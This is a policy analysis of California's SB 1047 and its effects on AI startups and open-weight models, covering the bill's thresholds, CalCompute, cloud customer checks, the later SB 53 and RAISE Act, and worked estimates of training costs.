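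The legislature did delete it, and the numbering of the enrolled text still jumps from section 22604 to 22606. Anthropic wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the committee had adopted many of the company's proposals the week before, so the deletion was probably part of the committee's August amendments. Other companies may have asked for the same change, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's request was decisive.

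Supporters made little use of the pricing rule even while it was in the bill. Wiener left it out of his July letter, where it would have helped him answer the charge that the bill favored large companies. The August amendments also removed a smaller source of possible help, the July draft's advisory committee on open-source AI, along with the Frontier Model Division. The committee would have studied tax credits for developers of open models that the bill did not cover.

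### CalCompute

Once the pricing rule was gone, the main help for startups left in the bill was CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The idea came from one of the sponsors, an advocacy group concerned with economic inequality and corporate power. In *SB 1047 our side of the story*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, reports secondhand that someone apparently made a deal to combine the group's proposal with the safety measures other sponsors wanted.

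When Wiener introduced the bill, Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, argued in a press release from Economic Security California Action (2024) that people with brilliant ideas could not pursue them because developing AI takes so much money and computing power. A public cloud, she argued, would give them the chance. This addresses a real obstacle for small firms, which must either raise money for computing or rent it from companies that may also be their competitors. According to the bill's opening findings, the state should make computing power accessible to "academic researchers and startups, in addition to large companies".

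The February draft described the CalCompute cluster in more detail than it described who could use it. It required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create the cluster, including a fully owned and hosted cloud platform and the staff to run it and train users. CalCompute would focus primarily on research into the safe deployment of large models, along with "equitable innovation". The consultants would determine which projects deserved support, so startups had no guarantee of access.

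By August, the legislature had reduced this to a requirement to plan the cluster. The enrolled bill called for a 14-member consortium drawn from universities, national laboratories, labor organizations, public interest groups, technical experts and state agencies, but reserved no seat for a startup. The consortium would report to the legislature by January 1, 2026, on what the cluster would cost, who might pay for it, how to govern it and who should be allowed to use it. CalCompute would be part of the University of California if possible, and the university could then accept private donations for it.

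Even the consortium could not start work until the legislature funded it in a budget act. The bill had placed the same condition on CalCompute since February. Supporters nevertheless described the cluster as if the bill guaranteed it. After the Senate vote in May, Economic Security California Action announced that SB 1047 "will create CalCompute", and in August Gandhi wrote that the bill "creates a public cloud computing cluster". If Newsom had signed the bill, startups would have received no computing power from CalCompute until the legislature had funded the study, considered the results and then funded the cluster.

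How much startups would have gained from the state's computing cluster depends on its size and budget, which the bill left open. Free time on even a modest cluster could greatly help a small firm that trains a specialized model or fine-tunes an open one. A startup trying to compete with the leading developers would need the state to build a cluster comparable to the largest private ones and let one company use much of it for weeks. Application startups mostly run other companies' models, so cheaper training would help them only indirectly.

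CalCompute is also a weak argument for the rest of SB 1047, because the legislature could have created the cluster without any safety duties. Chamber of Progress called the idea "commendable" in its letter opposing the bill, and Gandhi noted that the members of Congress who asked for a veto also supported CalCompute.

The CalCompute proposal returned in SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of that bill, the cluster was meant to "counter the imbalance in access to AI infrastructure". The sponsors and Wiener's office again announced that the legislation was creating CalCompute for startups and researchers. But a California Legislature analysis shows that SB 53, like SB 1047, provided only for a consortium to design the cluster, and only "upon appropriation". Economic Security California's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All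 Californians* (April 2026) says California has invested more than any other state in public broadband and public computing, but a state could lead in spending without having a cluster that startups can use.

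## Which startups would have been covered

SB 1047's final thresholds would have covered far fewer startups than its original ones. Under the final version, coverage also depended on the price of computing. Estimates published since the veto show roughly which developers would have met both the computing and cost tests.

### How the threshold changed

The February draft set its threshold at 10^26 operations "in 2024", according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. It also covered models that were trained with less computing power but performed about as well, and that clause was still in the bill when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed it in the spring.

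This clause threatened small developers more than any other part of the early definition. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a standard tied to the largest models of 2024 would have become cheaper to reach every year. If the cost had halved annually, a company could have matched a $100 million model for about $6 million four years later and would have had the same duties. Midha warned that more efficient training would widen the bill's coverage, and he would have been right about the spring drafts.

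The clause was gone by the time the privacy committee of the California State Assembly analyzed the bill in June. The definition now required both 10^26 operations and Wiener's new minimum of $100 million. Small teams with efficient models no longer had to worry about being covered, and neither did startups that expected 10^26 operations to become cheap.

Companies that adapt other developers' models got relief only in the August drafts, which LegiScan dates to the 19th and 22nd. Those drafts set a $10 million spending threshold for fine-tuning, which addressed most of Andreessen Horowitz's and Ng's objections to the rules for modified models.

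None of these changes exempted startups trying to compete with the large developers at the frontier. Both the February draft and the enrolled bill would have covered a startup that planned to spend $150 million on computing for one model.

The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* reduces the final version of the bill to a short test based on its two cost thresholds and on whether a company rented out a very large computing cluster. This is a good rule of thumb even though it omits the thresholds for computing operations. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the state could revise only those operation thresholds, so a company below the cost thresholds would have stayed outside the law unless the legislature changed it.

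### What the thresholds cost in practice

A startup could have estimated its position with one formula:

cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, uses essentially the same formula to estimate what companies spend on training. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2024, can in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. Chips wait for data part of the time, so a well-run training program might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4×10^14.

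At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. The bill would cover a model trained with that many operations at $2 per chip-hour, or about $139 million in total, but not at $1, or about $69 million. Fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations takes about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at the higher price and $21 million at the lower one, both above the $10 million floor.

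| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations at which training was covered | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | Operations at which fine-tuning was covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 | $42 million | 3×10^25 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4×10^26 | $21 million | 3×10^25 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9×10^26 | $10.4 million | 3×10^25 |
| $0.25 | $17 million | 5.8×10^26 | $5.2 million | 5.8×10^25 |

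When computing costs more than $1.44 an hour, anyone who runs 10^26 operations has also spent $100 million, so the dollar threshold makes no difference. Below that price, the threshold excludes models that pass the operations test. For fine-tuning, the dollar threshold matters only below 48 cents an hour. A fall in prices could therefore remove models from the law's coverage but never add any.

GPU prices in 2024 and 2025 were mostly above the crossover for training, the hourly price at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Epoch assumed $1.50 to $3 an hour when estimating the cost of one large model from that period, and $1.90 to $2.20 for another. Even at $1.50, 10^26 operations cost $104 million.

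Whether a startup was covered would have depended as much on how efficiently it used its chips as on their price. Some developers train partly with 8-bit numbers, which lets a chip perform up to twice as many operations per second. The bill counted every operation equally, whatever its precision. A startup that doubled its chips' speed this way could have run 10^26 operations for about $69 million, at $2 an hour per chip, without being covered. A startup that used its chips inefficiently would have paid more for the same operations and might have been covered when a more efficient rival was not.

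SB 1047 would have required a startup to calculate the cost of training a model using the average market price of computing power, even if it got a discount, owned its chips, or used free credits from a cloud provider.

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have lowered the training threshold, but the bill's $100 million cost floor would have limited the effect. By the same arithmetic, $100 million buys about 7.2×10^25 operations at $2 an hour, so even if the agency had cut the threshold to 10^25, models trained with fewer than 7.2×10^25 operations would not have been covered. At prices below $1.44 an hour, a cut would have had no effect.

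The agency would have had more room to lower the threshold for fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, $10 million buys 7.2×10^24 operations, about a quarter of the bill's threshold, so the agency could have lowered the cost at which fine-tuning was covered from $42 million to $10 million. Ng's fear of a lower threshold was reasonable for a company spending between those amounts to fine-tune a covered model, but a small team would spend far less.

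### Which developers passed the line

Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 operations, according to Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It was released in February 2025, less than five months after the veto. Elon Musk had founded its developer, xAI, in 2023.

The estimates of operations below come from Epoch AI, with the Grok 4 estimate taken from its research overview. The costs are calculated with the formula above, at $2 an hour.

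| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Approximate cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5×10^26 | $690 million | Yes |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | $640 million | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 (speculative) | $210 million | Probably |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 (imprecise) | $90 million | Unclear |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1×10^25 (imprecise) | $29 million | No |
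| Inflection-2 | Inflection | 1.0×10^25 | $14 million | No |

These costs are rough estimates. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours and a cost of $490 million, which implies that xAI got more computation from each chip than the table assumes. Grok 4 would have been covered on either estimate, and the dollar floor would have excluded it only if the price of a chip-hour fell below about 41 cents. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch estimated at 3.6×10^25 operations, the formula gives about $50 million. That is roughly consistent with the Anthropic chief executive's statement that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

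Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a model would have been covered. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the number of training operations from benchmark scores, a method that is typically wrong by a factor of about two. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 86 million chip-hours, which would cost about $130 million at Epoch's lowest price and perform about 1.2×10^26 operations at the speed assumed here. On that evidence, GPT-4.5 would have met both tests, though a regulator might have had to ask OpenAI for the actual figures.

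Epoch probably can't identify every covered model. It gives no figure for several Google models because the company has published too little about how it trained them. Epoch's overview still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it links to data from July 2026. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says its "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three, and its speculative ones by a factor of thirty.

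The overview names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (which it now calls SpaceXAI) as the leading AI developers. All five would probably have been covered by late 2026. Google and Meta are old and very large. Anthropic and xAI were young companies when Wiener introduced the bill, and both were raising money to catch up with larger rivals. Wiener's statement that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups" was therefore wrong if a startup is any young, investor-funded company, but right about the smaller companies most people have in mind. Mistral and Inflection were also prominent challengers, but their models in the table used about a fifth and a tenth, respectively, of the operations needed for coverage.

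### Would startups have grown into coverage?

Andreessen Horowitz supported its warning about future coverage by citing the fourfold annual growth in training computing. Epoch's overview puts the growth for frontier language models higher, at about fivefold a year since 2020. But these figures describe leading companies, and they count operations, which keep getting cheaper. Epoch's database shows spending on the largest models growing more slowly, at about 2.4 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same database to show that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

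A startup that spent $10 million on its largest training run and multiplied that spending by 2.4 every year would have reached $100 million in less than three years. It would have had to persuade investors to pay for each larger run. SB 1047 would never have covered a startup whose training budget stayed at $10 million, however fast the leading developers grew.

Total fundraising is a poor guide to when a startup would have trained a covered model, because most computing doesn't go into a finished model. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Even Epoch's highest assumptions, taken together, put GPT-4.5's final training run at about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of that. The rest went to other models and to experiments, including trial runs before the final one. A startup with less to spend on experiments might put a larger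 share into one run. But Andreessen Horowitz's observation that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million is still weak evidence of how many would have trained a covered model.

Some newer companies clearly have enough money for a training run at the $139 million threshold. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, had raised more than $1 billion by late 2025, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). The forecasting company FutureSearch lists rounds of $1 billion and $2 billion and a further $5 billion from Nvidia, which together would pay for more than fifty such runs. FutureSearch also counts about $2 billion in confirmed funding for Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded.

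Money alone would not have brought these companies under the bill. Safe Superintelligence had released no models or products by October 2026, and the best models from Thinking Machines were far behind the leaders, according to FutureSearch (2026). Neither fact shows how much computing power they used. A company privately training a model above the thresholds would have had to secure it and write a safety protocol before training began, even if it had no customers.

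Reflection AI more closely matches the startup that opponents described. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that it develops open-weight models, has received $800 million in investment from Nvidia, and rents computing power from SpaceX. According to FutureSearch, Reflection released the weights of Beam 1.0 in October 2026 and reportedly planned a larger model for early 2027. If that larger model cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, the bill would have covered Reflection within about three years of the debate.

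More companies will face this situation if spending keeps rising. In 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 estimates ranged from 61 in a conservative scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. SB 1047 would have covered fewer models, because some of these would have cost less than $100 million to train.

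On the other hand, the $100 million floor would have risen only with inflation. If the leading companies eventually spend billions of dollars on each model, a startup that spent $100 million could be far behind them and still have had duties that the legislature designed for the most advanced developers. The agency could have prevented this by raising the threshold for the number of operations, since the bill told it to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. Opponents mostly warned that a regulator could tighten the thresholds, but startups might have had more reason to worry that it would fail to loosen them.

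The bill also created a problem for companies just under the threshold, because several duties applied before training began, when a developer could only predict how many operations it would use. A startup that planned 9×10^25 operations and then extended the run because of promising results might have crossed the threshold without having met those duties. The enrolled bill had no grace period for this, so a cautious company would have had to comply in advance or stop training before it reached the threshold.

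### Identity checks on large cloud customers

A startup could also have come into contact with the law as a customer. For any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
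- repeat these checks before each use if the customer used that much computing repeatedly
- keep the customer's internet addresses and the times of access
- keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Few customers would have used that much. At the speed assumed above, a company renting 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations, and one renting 10,000 chips would need about nine and a half months. The threshold could be lower for a customer that might fine-tune a covered model, since the bill's definition included heavily fine-tuned versions. A customer with 10,000 chips could reach that lower threshold in about three months.

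The checks, however, would have applied to any customer using resources that "would be sufficient" for training, whether or not it trained a model. A successful application startup might rent 10,000 chips for a year just to answer its users' questions. That comes to about 88 million chip-hours, more than the 69 million in the training example, so the cloud company would probably have had to check the startup.

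The questions would have been a small burden for most businesses. A cloud provider already knows who its paying customers are, and the bill let operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's. The shutdown requirement was more serious because it covered models that a customer was running as well as those it was training. Operators would have had to be able to cut a customer off, but the bill did not specify when to do so. A startup that depended on one cloud provider would have wanted its contract to set out when it could be cut off.

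The bill's definition of a computing cluster also limited how many operators it covered. A cluster needed a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or about half as many at 8-bit. The bill didn't specify which precision to use. Either way, a startup could usually have avoided the checks by renting from a smaller provider.

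### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's 2025 law, SB 53 (the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*), keeps the 10^26 figure but treats young companies differently. It has no minimum training cost. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", according to the National Law Review. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

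Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It reported in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the operations threshold. A developer that meets only the operations test has lighter duties, mainly a high-level transparency report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, or training a model on a larger one's outputs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The final amendments replaced the spending test with a $500 million revenue test like California's.

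Suppose a startup has raised $2 billion, earned $20 million last year and now trains a model with 2×10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $278 million.

| Law | Test for the main duties | Result for this startup |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million for one model | All the duties, starting before training |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Lighter duties only |
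| RAISE Act, first version | Frontier model and at least $100 million spent on computing | Main duties apply |
| RAISE Act, final version | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Main duties don't apply |

The revenue test largely removes the objection about frontier challengers, at least until they become commercially successful. Anthropic, for example, was on course for annualized revenue of $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Axios, far above the limit. The drawback is that the startup in the example might build a model as dangerous as any of Anthropic's and have fewer duties because it hadn't yet sold much. Safe Superintelligence could be such a company, since it has billions of dollars from investors and no products.

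A startup's investors can affect whether it meets SB 53's revenue test. The law adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, and the law firm Steptoe warns that affiliates could include major investors. The law defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with an ordinary minority stake shouldn't count. But FutureSearch cites a report that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or buy the company. If Nvidia bought Reflection, it would immediately meet the test because Nvidia's revenue would count.

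SB 53 could also cover some developers that SB 1047 would have exempted. Its operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It has no dollar floor, so its threshold becomes cheaper to cross as computing prices fall. If an hour of chip time cost 50 cents, a startup could pass 10^26 operations for $35 million and have to publish a transparency report, though SB 1047 would not have covered it. The report would take much less work than SB 1047's audits, so few startups would prefer the older bill for this reason.

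Both later laws also dropped SB 1047's checks on cloud customers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, closer to what the industry already did, had become law.

### Newsom's objection to the threshold

Startups feared that SB 1047's thresholds might cover too many companies, but Newsom vetoed the bill for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so.

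He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The standards would have applied to a large model that drafted emails but not to a small model that helped run a power station.

Newsom shared the opponents' general concern about curtailing innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he did not mention startups, competition or open models in his message. He also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that California might have to act without Congress but would need to rely on evidence.

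A law that addressed Newsom's main criticism of the bill could have been worse for startups. Newsom argued that the $100 million threshold left out smaller models that might be dangerous, but the threshold also protected young companies. If regulators judged models by their actual risks, they would have to examine small models used in medicine, biology or infrastructure, which are the kind that young companies build.

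A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which still covers models based on how much computing was used to train them and applies most of its requirements only to companies with large revenues. It does not cover small, specialized models, no matter how dangerous they are.

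## What would have happened to the open models startups use

A startup below all of SB 1047's thresholds could still have depended on a company above them. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported in July 2024 that many startups use open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Lofgren feared that companies like Meta would stop publishing these models, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described this as opponents' ultimate fear.

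The objection describes a chain of events:

1. A startup downloads an open-weight model and builds a product on it.
2. Under the bill, the upstream developer (the company that trained the model) stays responsible for some of what other people's copies can do.
3. The developer can't monitor those copies or call them back.
4. To limit its risk, it delays its next model, publishes a smaller one, or sells access and keeps the weights to itself.
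5. The startup has to find another model, even though the bill gave it no duties.

Both sides accepted that nobody can take back model weights once they are published. They disagreed about how much responsibility the developer would have kept under the bill, and whether that responsibility would have changed the developer's plans.

### Responsibility for other people's copies

The California Legislature's enrolled text would have barred developers from releasing a model if it or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers' tests would also have had to account for later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. A company that planned to publish weights would therefore have had to test the finished model, which might refuse dangerous requests, and also consider what it would do once someone had removed the refusals.

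This responsibility passed to someone else only if that person became a developer by fine-tuning the model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A careful company could not have assumed it was free of responsibility for cheaply fine-tuned copies, even though the bill, read literally, did not count them as derivatives. Anyone who modifies a model starts from an unmodified copy, which did count as a derivative, and the bill also covered harms that the original model "materially enabled".

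After releasing a model, a developer would have had fewer duties toward copies of it than many critics believed. It would have had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, and to report safety incidents only for the original model and those copies. Wiener's *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) described the shutdown rule as friendlier to open developers than to closed ones, because an open developer's duty would end when it published the weights.

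But this made the decision to publish a model's weights more important. A company that sells access to a closed model can block a dangerous use when it discovers one, or withdraw the model, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. The bill required developers to reevaluate their safeguards every year, and the developer of an open model might then find a danger it could no longer remove.

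Two other provisions fit open models badly. One compared a developer's protocol with those of other companies that developed similarly powerful models. If those companies kept their models closed, they could monitor customers and suspend accounts, and an open developer's protocol might have looked weak by comparison. The other required the protocol to make compliance with it a condition of possessing or operating the developer's model and its derivatives. A company can impose that condition on its employees but has no practical way to impose it on everyone who downloads the model.

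The enrolled text also limited the developer's liability to harms that its creation or release of the model had caused or materially enabled. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that judges would often ask whether an attacker could have done the same damage anyway. If an attacker used a new open model to disable a power grid, but an older open model would have worked just as well, the new model's developer would have had a good defense. That defense would have failed if only the new model was capable enough. The bill would therefore have put the most legal risk on the company with the most capable open model, and less on companies that published similar models later.

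Wiener argued that developers already faced this kind of liability under ordinary negligence law. If he was right, Meta accepted a similar risk every time it published a model, and the bill mainly added testing, audits and a state enforcer. These additions could still have affected a release. An attorney general who believed a model was too dangerous would have had a strong reason to go to court before its developer published the weights, because a court order could not recall them afterward.

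### What the amendments changed

| Draft | When a modified copy stopped being the original developer's responsibility | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 5 | Never, unless it was an "entirely independently trained" model | Those held by "a person" | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities to qualify for an exemption |
| June 5 | After fine-tuning with more than 25 percent of the original computing | Those held by the developer or a cluster operator, except under some public licenses | Reasonable assurance, for the same exemption |
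| June 20 | After fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations | Modified and unmodified copies the developer controlled; unclear for the "covered model" itself | Reasonable assurance |
| Enrolled | After fine-tuning with 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | Only those the developer controlled | Reasonable care |

The spring drafts were the worst for open models. Under those drafts, thezvi pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a company that published weights might have been fully liable for an unrelated model that someone else later trained from them. He supported the bill and had suggested a fix much like the 25 percent rule. The June 5 draft also required developers to give other companies enough information to tell whether those companies had passed that limit.

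The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then replaced the percentage with a fixed number, 3×10^25 operations. That is 30 percent of the operations used to train a model with 10^26, slightly more than under the old rule, but only 6 percent for a model trained with 5×10^26, about as many as Grok 4. For any model trained with more than 1.2×10^26 operations, the fixed number ended the original developer's responsibility sooner than the percentage did, and the difference grew with the number of training operations.

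But both limits were far above the amount of computing needed to change a model's behavior. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of copies that others had fine-tuned with nearly a third of the original computing, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." It kept that limit and gave the state the power to revise it from 2027.

The shutdown rule improved in stages. For derivatives, the July draft limited the duty to shut down to copies the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz objected in August that the draft set no such limit for the "covered model" itself. The firm read the wording correctly, but the draft also defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was probably already exempt. The enrolled text settled the question by adding that limit to covered models.

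Safe Secure AI listed other changes made in August that helped open models. Developers would record their specific tests before release, when they had a model to examine, instead of committing to them before training. Companies that fine-tuned an open model would count only their own computing toward the threshold, not the computing others had used for earlier fine-tuning.

Some of the bill's protections for startups would have worked against the developers whose models they use. A high fine-tuning threshold would have let a startup adapt a model without becoming responsible for it, but the original developer would have stayed responsible for longer.

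### What open-model developers said

Meta, which published the Llama models, sent Wiener a letter in June. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted Meta's complaint that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required companies to meet standards that did not exist. Local News Matters quoted Meta as writing that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California".

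Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote jointly on August 8. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that develops open models, and Hugging Face runs a website where people share them. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute, but they warned that the draft would directly harm small businesses that depended on open-source technology. They asked Wiener to:

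- explain what "reasonable assurance" required, since the draft stated only that it did not mean certainty
- reconsider the duty to identify tests that would give this assurance, especially for derivatives
- require the state to update the thresholds regularly, in consultation with the open-source community and others
- broaden the definition of an open-source model to include those released with some restrictions on use.

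The August amendments addressed much of this criticism. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases, and changed when developers had to specify their tests. The enrolled text doesn't define an open-source model, so the objection that the definition was too narrow no longer applied. It also gave the open-source community a seat on the board that would approve the annual threshold updates.

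Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged many positive changes but objected that the bill still did not require the board to update the thresholds as AI proved safe. The bill did direct the state to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, which gave the state grounds to exempt models that proved harmless. But the bill did not specify how much evidence was enough, so a developer of open models could not have known when they would be exempted.

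Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research company Answer.AI, opposed the bill on more basic grounds. His *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) makes much the same argument as Ng's about the electric motor, but with word processors and web browsers as the examples. The joint letter's example was a ransom note typed on a word processor.

The comparison to a word processor is weak for the harms the bill covered. The bill applied only when a model materially enabled a catastrophe, and a word processor does little to help a kidnapper, who could write the ransom note by hand. Understanding AI's example of a truck is better, because a truck can materially help someone who fills it with fertilizer and fuel to make a bomb, yet nobody would ban trucks for that reason. It was unclear whether SB 1047 would have let a developer defend a release by pointing to the model's benefits.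 Negligence law usually weighs an activity's usefulness against its risks, so a court might well have accepted this defense, but a cautious lawyer could not have promised that it would.

Supporters were most convincing when they answered the claim that the bill banned open models outright. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* noted that the shutdown rule left companies free to publish. Wiener called the claim of an effective ban false, but in his May letter he had promised to protect open-sourcing only "in the vast majority of cases". Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a company from publishing a model, that was a sign the company should have been stopped. So some supporters expected the bill to prevent some releases and thought it should.

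Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, written about an early draft of the bill, argues that the freedom to make derivatives is of little use to people who only adapt models if nobody can publish the original. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, warned that the bill would limit startups' access to advanced models and make them rely more on proprietary systems.

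### Could a large open model have met the standard?

Howard (2024) argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that no open model above the threshold could have met the bill's safety requirement. Anyone can quickly fine-tune a published model for any purpose, so its developer cannot show before release that the model is safe. If the law required developers to show this, he reasoned, they could never release such models, and companies building applications would have to pay commercial providers or fall behind.

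His evidence was a version of Qwen 2, an open model from China. The original model's answers described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China and denied that detention camps existed in Xinjiang. Other developers fine-tuned the model for about 0.03 percent of its original training time. The new version's answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state with a disputed status and said that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

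The same proportion of a model at SB 1047's threshold would be 3×10^22 operations, or about 21,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $42,000, less than half a percent of the $10 million at which the bill would have made someone other than the original developer responsible. Howard was clearly right that people can remove a developer's safeguards cheaply.

This does not mean that every large open model is dangerous. The fine-tuning in Howard's example changed which answers the model gave on subjects it had probably already learned about. The example did not show that a few hours of fine-tuning can teach a model to design a biological weapon if it has no relevant knowledge. A developer could leave the most dangerous material out of the training data. It could also remove its own model's refusals, ask experts to try to misuse it, and publish the weights if they failed. Wiener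 expected most developers to be in this position for some time, because he thought even the next generation of models probably would not have the capabilities the bill targeted.

The bill did not specify how much effort reasonable care required of a developer. The original developer would have remained responsible for a copy that someone else fine-tuned with almost 3×10^25 operations, and reproducing that much fine-tuning for a single test would have cost roughly $42 million. Reasonable care would hardly have required this, but companies would have had to wait for guidance or court decisions to learn how much less would be enough.

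If a model had failed the test, though, the bill would probably have kept its weights private, and the startups that wanted them would have lost out. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious customers and keep selling access, but once a model's weights are published, the only safeguard left is whatever the model never learned.

Howard proposed regulating the deployment of AI systems, meaning their use in a product or service, rather than the release of models. This would have removed the legal risk for open developers and protected startups' supply of models. It would also have removed most of the bill's protection against deliberate attacks, because an attacker would deploy the model themselves and have no intention of complying. Howard accepted that such rules can define illegal behavior but not prevent it.

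### Which open models were large enough?

The bill would not have immediately affected the models startups were using in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published that July, was by far the most powerful open-weight model up to then, according to Understanding AI. Meta trained it with 3.8×10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. By the formula in the previous section, that training takes about 26 million chip-hours and costs $53 million at $2 an hour, or $79 million at $3. At either price, the model was below the $100 million floor, so the state could not have brought it under the law later by lowering the operations threshold.

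Meta's next Llama model might have been covered. It would have reached 10^26 operations with only 2.6 times as much computing as the previous one. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and at that rate the increase would take about seven months. A startup using Llama in 2024 could have kept its model, but it had reason to wonder whether Meta would publish a much larger one.

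Understanding AI predicted that if Meta and other open developers decided never to publish a covered model, the market might divide into strong proprietary models and much weaker open ones. How much weaker depends largely on what the leading companies spend. Once computing costs less than about $1.44 per chip-hour, the largest exempt model is one that costs $100 million. Epoch put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, so at the same prices an exempt model could use about a fifth as much computing. If spending on the largest models kept growing 2.4 times a year, as it has in Epoch's data, that fraction would fall to about a twelfth after one year and a twenty-eighth after two.

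This exaggerates the harm because it assumes that developers would have withheld every covered model, even those that passed their tests. Exempt models would also have kept improving as computing got cheaper and developers learned to use it better. Understanding AI noted that labs were already releasing mid-sized models that outperformed the largest ones of the previous generation. A startup would have had better open models each year, though it might have fallen further behind competitors who could pay for closed ones.

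Startups also had foreign alternatives. In June 2024, Howard rated two Chinese open models, Qwen 2 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, as generally stronger than Llama 3 70B, Meta's best at the time. He predicted that restricting Californian developers would make Americans rely more on Chinese software. Even if the bill applied to companies based elsewhere, as Wiener maintained, the state would have struggled to collect a penalty from a foreign company with no offices or assets in California. Startups could still have downloaded that company's model.

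The number of startups that would have had to switch is hard to estimate. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that startups relied on open models because they were cheaper and more widely accessible, and the joint letter described how such models lowered barriers for small companies. Neither gave a number or distinguished startups that needed the newest open model from those that could use an older one.

### Why companies publish or withhold weights

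A company that spends tens of millions of dollars training a model has to benefit somehow from publishing it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his reasons for publishing Meta's models in an essay that Understanding AI quoted. He wrote that Meta had saved billions of dollars when suppliers adopted its published server and data center designs as standards. Meta had also benefited from other people's improvements to software it had published. He expected open models to help spread the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

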